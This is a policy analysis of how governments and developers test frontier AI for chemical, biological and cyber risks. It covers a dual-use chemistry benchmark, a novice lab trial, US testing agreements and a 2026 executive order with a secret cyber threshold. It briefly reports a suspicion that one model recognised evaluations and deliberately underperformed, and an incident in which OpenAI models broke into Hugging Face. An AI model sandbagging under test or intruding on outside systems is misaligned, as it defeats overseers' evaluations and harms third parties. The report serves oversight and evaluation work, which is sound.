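DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as how to design and make molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. Developers find such requests the hardest to handle, because refusing all of them would make a model useless to chemists.

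Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, chance alone could move the best score by about four percentage points in either direction. The gap between the best and typical models is therefore real, but a difference of two or three points between models would mean little.

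These scores measure how much chemistry the models know, but Scale wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from them. The scores alone provide no baseline for that. A model might score 67% on questions that a novice could answer with a search engine, or it might answer most of the easy questions and fail at the one step that matters.

Scale's researchers were more surprised that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use. This is not necessarily a fault, since most people who ask such questions have ordinary reasons. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'. These results suggest that models often detect the danger but do not weigh it properly, which could help a developer improve its safeguards.

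Scale has not released the questions. AI developers train their models on text from the internet, so a published benchmark can end up in the training data. A model may then remember the answers and score higher even if its understanding of chemistry has not improved. Max Fenkell, who leads government relations at Scale, said that governments need tests the models have never seen. But unless testers run a model on their own computers, they have to send each question to the developer's servers, where it may remain in the company's records, though without the official answer.

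Because the questions are secret, outside chemists cannot check whether the answers are right or the danger ratings are sensible. CAISSI could let a few independent chemists examine a sample of the questions, answers and ratings under a confidentiality agreement. These chemists would not need security clearances unless the questions drew on classified information.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also withheld its prompts when it released the results of covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in November 2026. It did not reveal which platform gave which answers. GAO found that all four supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, but according to MeriTalk the scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, so the results do not measure biological or chemical safeguards.

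### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners do practical biology comes from a trial that used no classified information, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

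The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Neither group had an instructor or written protocols, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

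The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
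| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

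Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the three central tasks, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Those in the AI group who succeeded also did so about six days earlier. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

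The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task that involved assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and materials, which a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

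The trial was partly independent. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of its two funders, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The board also included experts in virology and national security, who considered the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. An advisory board like this is a simple way for people with security experience to advise on open research.

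### What the trial can show about later models

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners who had received four hours of training in using AI, and a trained biologist would ask better questions and recognise more of the mistakes. Models have also improved since. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many older test questions no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a record score for the company's newest model on a test that includes interpreting real biological data.

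Better models would probably help more with errors of information than with manual skill. A stronger model could avoid the wrong DNA sequences in the trial, and correcting them might noticeably raise the completion rate because they affected one of the three central tasks. A model cannot do the pipetting for a beginner, but it may become better at explaining from a photograph what went wrong. That would only help people who share photographs, and 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image.

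In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, and then join all the steps together. The results therefore do not set an upper or lower limit on what later models could do. But they show that high scores on written tests can greatly overstate what a beginner will achieve, including scores on DualChem and on most government evaluations that use only questions and answers.

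Repeating the same trial with newer models and more participants would be most useful. Most of the original tasks and success criteria could stay the same, so a change in the AI group's results relative to the internet group would be some evidence of how the newer models differ from the earlier ones.

### What developers concluded in 2026

OpenAI rates biological and chemical capabilities together. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking.

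OpenAI decided in August 2025 to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol the same rating in November 2026. High covers a wide range, so models with the same rating can differ in capability, and OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November system card by the blogger thezvi, describes slightly lower scores than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and small gains on the tests for Critical.

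Outside evaluators disagreed about Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements over earlier models, SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and declines, and two experts judged it weak at thinking up new threats. The three evaluations may have measured different skills, since a model can become better at laboratory planning without having more original ideas. Thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and did less well than it could have. This is a guess, though OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being evaluated. If the guess is right, government testers will have the same problem, even if the developer has removed the model's safeguards.

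Anthropic has drawn more limited conclusions, for example that Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass its most capable model. In Anthropic's creative biology trial, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled people's performance. That result looks very different from the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but Anthropic used a newer model and had participants produce ideas and plans. Both results could be correct if AI now helps people plan biological work much more than it helps them carry it out.

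Neither company's conclusions amount to an estimate of how likely anyone is to make a weapon. To make that estimate, a developer would also need to know who is trying and what is stopping them. OpenAI is writing four scenarios to help it prepare for the Critical level. Officials who have read the intelligence could tell the company which one seems least realistic, even if they could not explain why.

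## The US testing agreements with five developers, and the halt to public reports

The US Commerce Department's testing centre has signed agreements with five AI developers that allow other agencies to take part in its tests. Several other agencies have secrets that could help in judging a model. The Energy Department, for example, knows how nuclear weapons work, and intelligence agencies may know which groups are looking for a pathogen. If six agencies each made their own arrangements with the five developers, they would need thirty agreements, and each developer would have to give its unreleased models to six offices.

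### How two agreements became five

The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and setting standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

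NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and do other research with the developers. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Developers can use what they learn to make voluntary improvements to their products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

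Some of these terms are loose. Developers "frequently" remove safeguards, which means they sometimes leave them in place. NIST wrote only that the agreements support testing in classified environments, whereas Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place in them.

NIST did not include the agreements in its announcement. It did not explain how long before release a developer should hand over a model, whether the developer has to wait for the results, who decides what to publish, or what happens if testers find something dangerous. Since participation is voluntary, a developer could presumably release the model anyway, although the government has other ways to prevent that.

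Sharing test results is simplest when no classified information is involved, as when CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It becomes harder when the reason for a test, or the correct answer to a question, is classified.

### How agencies with classified knowledge take part

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST did not list the member agencies in its May announcement or say whether the feedback goes to CAISI, the developer or both.

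An intelligence analyst who knows where a group is stuck in making a nerve agent could request a test of that step through the taskforce. Government chemists with clearances could write the questions, and CAISI could put them to the model on a classified system. CAISI could then advise the developer to strengthen safeguards in that area of chemistry, without revealing which agency asked or why.

A single contact helps protect the secret, because a developer that receives requests on many subjects from one office can't easily tell which came from intelligence. But the analyst's concern has to pass through several people before it reaches an engineer, and each may have to remove some detail. The engineer may end up with advice too general to use, much like the feedback Anthropic gets from NNSA.

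President Biden's 2024 memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the centre's work and assigned it to the Energy Department. Anthropic has dealt directly with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It is unclear whether the renegotiated agreements changed this division of responsibility.

The Energy Department can also help with chemical and biological tests. In a 2024 memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, it and its national laboratories agreed to lend the testing centre their technical capacity and scientific expertise (Department of Energy, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). One of the main aims was to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. The laboratories already have cleared scientists and approved computers, which would be expensive for a small civilian office to provide itself.

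The two departments also planned to work on privacy-enhancing technologies, some of which let two parties use data together without showing it to each other. In principle, officials could use these methods to ask a model secret questions without the developer seeing them, and the developer could allow this without handing over the model's weights. But the Energy Department mentioned only protecting personal and commercial data, and some of these methods are far too slow for large models.

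The memorandum, which predates the Trump administration, records what the departments intend to do. The announcement gave no budget, staff numbers or deadlines. No public result shows that the two departments have completed a classified chemical or biological evaluation.

### Following one model through the process

In mid-2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Officials worried that such models could carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department's testing centre was only peripherally involved.

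The table shows what happens to the models at each stage of CAISI's process. The middle column draws on Transformer's account and the published terms of the agreements, and the last column lists what those sources leave out.

| Step | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supplies the model | Anthropic has had a testing agreement since 2024 | The date, and whether Anthropic removed the safeguards |
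| CAISI chooses tests and testers | Other agencies may take part | Which agencies did, and what they asked for |
| CAISI runs the tests | It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline | The subjects, the length of the tests, and whether they took place in a classified environment |
| Anthropic gets the findings | CAISI's director held technical meetings with the company | What CAISI told Anthropic |
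| Officials get the findings | The director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities | Whether CAISI gave officials a written assessment or a recommendation |
| The government decides | The Commerce Department restricted access | How much weight the test results carried |
| CAISI tests again after release | The agreements allow it | Whether CAISI did so |
| CAISI publishes the results | It had stopped publishing assessments in June | Any results |

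The timing raises a question about the agreements' main purpose. If CAISI first tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, CAISI may have had little or no time to test it before release. CAISI may also have tested an earlier version that nobody has described.

Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Politico had named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, met Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. This is good evidence that CAISI did not make the decision, but weaker evidence that its results did not matter, because officials may have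 relied on a classified finding without mentioning it.

According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The same is true of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. CAISI may have found nothing, finished too late for the cards, focused on what the models could do, or found flaws that it could not let the companies describe.

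### More than 40 evaluations, with few public results

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. NIST's announcement did not list the models, subjects or results, so it is unclear how many of the tests concerned weapons.

The public results include the joint American and British evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and a study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model underperformed in areas such as accuracy, security and cost efficiency. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI did not need an agreement with the company to test them. The report was useful to people choosing between models, but it did not cover the tests CAISI was running under its agreements with US developers.

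### The halt in June 2026

In early June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while the government implemented an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

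Officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed it that month without explanation.

Some administration officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who controls testing. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over that work. The order brought in security agencies, including the National Security Agency, which was to run classified cyber benchmarks. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

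The halt lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported that by early August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. But the framework was still secret in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

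It is unclear whether the halt covered everything. In August, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticized CAISI for leaving a subject out of its latest work, which suggests that some of that work was still public. In October, Scale AI released scores from DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISI. Officials may have let a private partner publish scores that CAISI could not publish itself, or the halt may have applied only to full assessments of individual models.

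### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties have asked the administration for answers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about reports of the halt. His letter, released on 30 June, was one of the earliest (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and argued that good research from its experts helps American developers of models and benchmarks compete.

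On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to AI models. They warned that an unpredictable "black-box" process could lead companies and governments to choose Chinese models instead. They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to six officials, including the secretary of state and the national cyber director, perhaps because it was unclear who was in charge. The senators requested a public reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

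Ten days later, Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and why it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The danger from weapons is a weak reason to withhold those findings, because a report on political censorship would not help anyone build a weapon.

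The Commerce Department has a poor record of replying to such letters. On 16 October, Zoe Lofgren, the leading Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that it had not formally answered any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years". She gave it until 6 November to respond, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The press release does not mention CAISI, which the department runs.

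In the autumn, Democratic Senator Cantwell and Republican Senator Rounds urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### Changes of director and a new name

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and held the post for four days. According to the Washington Post, the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him a week later and resigned in July, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported.

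NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, and Raman had been looking at candidates for the permanent post. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

By October it also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name does not by itself give CAISSI new powers.

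On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the three officials have formally changed jobs.

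Cairncross was preparing to leave later that month. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. She could in principle reverse the halt that Cairncross helped order, but no change was announced with her appointment.

### A budget of about $10 million

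Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer, which counts the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

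CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May. Its total funding works out to roughly half a million dollars for each, but it also has to fund other work, including developing standards. Kratsios told Congress that government struggles to recruit testing experts because private companies pay much more, and he supported giving the centre more money.

A bill to make the centre permanent would give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre would need.

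### Would publishing the results help attackers?

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, and it has not publicly justified the halt by arguing that detailed results help attackers. A Defense Department official made this argument in a similar case, after the office that tests new US weapons removed its reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. The official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

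The same reasoning applies to some AI tests, since a comparison of models could show an attacker which one to use. A detailed description of a jailbreak would be worse, especially if the developer had not fixed the flaw. Reports that seem harmless by themselves could also show a pattern when read together.

Critics of the Pentagon's decision suspect it was meant to avoid scrutiny. The department had already cut the testing office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that public reports help ensure the military fixes serious faults before they injure or kill service members. People with a Defense Department access card can still read the reports, but taxpayers and most independent experts cannot.

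The critics' argument is stronger for AI models in one respect. Developers take part voluntarily, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. Publishing a report lets customers and journalists ask the developer what it has done about the problem, whereas the developer and the officials who receive a secret report can ignore it without anyone outside noticing.

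But public reports were one of several outside checks. UK AISI also tests American models, and developers describe some of its findings in their system cards. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that review their safety practices. All of these checks depend on the developers, which can limit the firms' access or stop using them.

Even before the halt, the public had little information about US models because CAISI had published only a small part of its work. Resuming publication on the old terms would mainly restore the reports on Chinese models, which are the easiest to justify publishing, and would leave most of the testing secret.

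As with the nuclear tests, CAISSI could name the models and general subjects it had tested without giving attackers useful details. It could also wait until a developer had fixed a fault before describing it, and give Congress the dangerous details in a classified annex. Such reports would be less useful for checking AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that people who look only at the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way. Outsiders would need the full record of what an agent did, and that record may contain details that would help an attacker.

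### Should the White House control the centre?

The dispute over Mythos and Fable is the best argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House. Senior officials made the decision without relying much on the centre's technical experts. If those experts worked in the White House, they could explain what a test result means before the president's advisers chose a policy. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need for the move.

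Supporters also think greater prominence could bring the centre more money. The TRAINS Taskforce depends on agencies sharing intelligence and expertise with the testers, and the White House might find it easier to make reluctant agencies do so. It could also settle conflicts between CAISSI and the security agencies more quickly than the Commerce Department can.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Appointees could also exaggerate findings about a company the president disliked. Burns's removal makes this worry more credible, because the White House apparently objected to his previous employer rather than to his work. Outsiders who cannot read CAISI's reports would find either kind of interference very hard to detect.

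Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines other risks, including those to privacy and civil rights. Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer has a role in it. Their background may help with weapons risks, but they are used to keeping information secret. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers.

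The centre's independence at the Commerce Department is limited too. The department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with delaying a profitable product for safety reasons, and its secretary answers to the president. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department already has the laboratories and secure computers needed for classified tests, but it also buys and uses the developers' models.

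CAISI could send a few specialists to brief the president's advisers while its director kept control of the testers, remained responsible for their findings and decided what to publish. Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, and would require a study of whether it should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects the bill to help the centre do its existing work slightly better. Protecting its findings from political pressure would probably also require a law that sets out who can remove the director and when the centre must publish.

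## The 2026 executive order on secret tests of AI cyber capabilities

In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to build a secret test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to choose a secret threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can let the government examine it before outside partners get it. The developer may learn that its model has reached the threshold without learning what the threshold is. In the nuclear case, by contrast, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could build into a classifier.

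### What Section 3 orders

Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers new models, gives the work to three departments:

- the Treasury;
- the Defense Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems;
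- the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave those carrying it out 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, and NIST, the parent agency of the testing centre CAISI.

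The agencies must build and maintain the benchmark, which is to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and they can change its tasks or threshold as models improve. They share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so they can decide how much to tell a company, if anything.

The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting other officials, but the order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. The sentence immediately follows a clause about determining the threshold, so it could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, interpret the sentence to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed the threshold.

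Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to these partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. A company that planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and the public might not get the model until November.

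Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A later section says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer therefore could not use the order to sue over a mistaken designation, though it might have other legal grounds.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection, their colleague Theo Bearman argues that the government should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover. O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that companies use internally and never plan to release, since these are often their most capable.

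### What a developer can do with a verdict

Suppose a company submits a model a month before launch, and the NSA replies only that the model is covered. The company learns that officials consider the model unusually capable, but not whether they were worried about its ability to find unknown software flaws, to write code that exploits them, or to move through a network unnoticed. It also doesn't learn whether the model barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

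| What the company may want to do | Is the verdict enough? | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch or limit it to known customers | Yes | Nothing |
| Guard the model's weights more closely | Yes | Nothing |
| Block the skill that took the model over the line | No | The name of the skill |
| Show that a new safeguard works | No | Further tests of the safeguard |
| Keep the next model below the line | Only roughly | The threshold, or many more verdicts |
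| Dispute a mistake | No | The tasks and the scores |

Broad precautions in cyber security hinder defenders because they ask models many of the same questions as attackers. A hospital's security staff, for example, may want a model to find flaws in the hospital's software. An AI company that doesn't know which of its model's skills worried the NSA may block those staff along with criminals.

The company also learns little about its filters from the verdict. Trump ordered a test of capabilities, and a filter changes only what users can get from a model. If the NSA tests a version with reduced safeguards, even excellent filters won't keep the model from being covered. Filters may lower the score if the NSA tests the version meant for customers, but the result will then depend partly on how hard the testers tried to get round them. The company knows which version it handed over, but not how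 the NSA allowed for filters when it set the threshold.

In principle, a company could work out the threshold from repeated verdicts. Suppose it scores its models from 0 to 100 on its own cyber test, which ranks models in the same order as the NSA's. It submits a version that scores 50. If that version is covered, the threshold is at 50 or below, so the company next submits one that scores 25. Each verdict halves the remaining range, and after seven verdicts the range is less than one point wide. But if each verdict took 30 days, the search would take about seven months, and the NSA could move the threshold in the meantime. A real company might submit only a few models a year. If it learned that a model scoring 60 was not covered and one scoring 80 was, it would know only that the threshold lay between them.

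A model that receives a "not covered" verdict may still be dangerous. It may be just below the threshold, or it may pose kinds of danger that the benchmark does not measure.

Developers are still better placed in cyber testing than in nuclear testing, because they can measure many cyber skills themselves. A company that learns its model is covered can check its own results for the skills that improved most and strengthen the safeguards on those skills. The order also lets officials tell a developer much more than whether its model is covered. They could name the skill that caused concern, much as UK AISI told OpenAI about particular weaknesses, or explain the decision in full to employees with security clearances.

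### Since the August deadline

The White House finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified but the framework is not. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

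On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with AI companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also attended. Two days after the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. These accounts do not establish which companies have submitted a model under the framework, or whether the NSA has designated any.

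Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Developers cannot read the classified threshold and, if this report is accurate, the unclassified definition does not help them guess it.

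The framework also reportedly excludes open models. This avoids burdening their developers, but an early check matters most for these models because their release can't be undone. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Some developers of open models see the exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

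The reported safety measures for the review mainly protect the submitted model. Companies would keep it in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the measure would also limit a company's internal use of an unreleased model, a risk that earlier proposals for AI oversight often missed.

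*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described further work on secret safety measures in early August, while technology companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. It is unclear whether the two sides agreed on anything beyond the framework. A company that sells to the government has a reason to accept such measures even if it doubts they are useful, and outsiders cannot judge the measures because they are secret.

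Even the companies involved may not have a copy of the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that participants were essentially relying on memory. It also reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm. OpenAI had confirmed such an incident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

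Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes the test more realistic, because a model can change considerably late in development. But it leaves little time to act on the result. Within a few weeks, a company can tighten its filters or postpone the launch, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous skill may take much longer.

Bearman warns that even 30 days may be too short, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Officials may also want to use the model to find flaws in government systems during the same period.

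The White House has been more open about a separate agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, but outsiders can read what the companies promised and check whether they met the deadlines.

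### How voluntary is it?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that developers cannot decline the label, even though they can decline to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying the NSA decides on the label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that developers cannot decline the label, but Section 3 attaches no duties to it, and the NSA cannot properly test a closed model before release unless the developer cooperates.

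Trump could not have created a licence with this order. According to Just Security, a legal website, he would have needed to invoke an existing law, which he did not do, or get a new one from Congress. But the administration has other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, cites both cases as proof that the order actually set up an involuntary approval system.

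The two cases show that refusing the government can harm a developer. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because it did not yet exist and the restriction on Anthropic rested on a different power. But a developer that remembers what happened in June will probably not feel free to decline a review in the autumn. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary process to become a standard that companies feel they have to meet.

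If large developers decline to take part, the arrangement will not cover their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a possible gap, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

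### One official sets the standard and applies it

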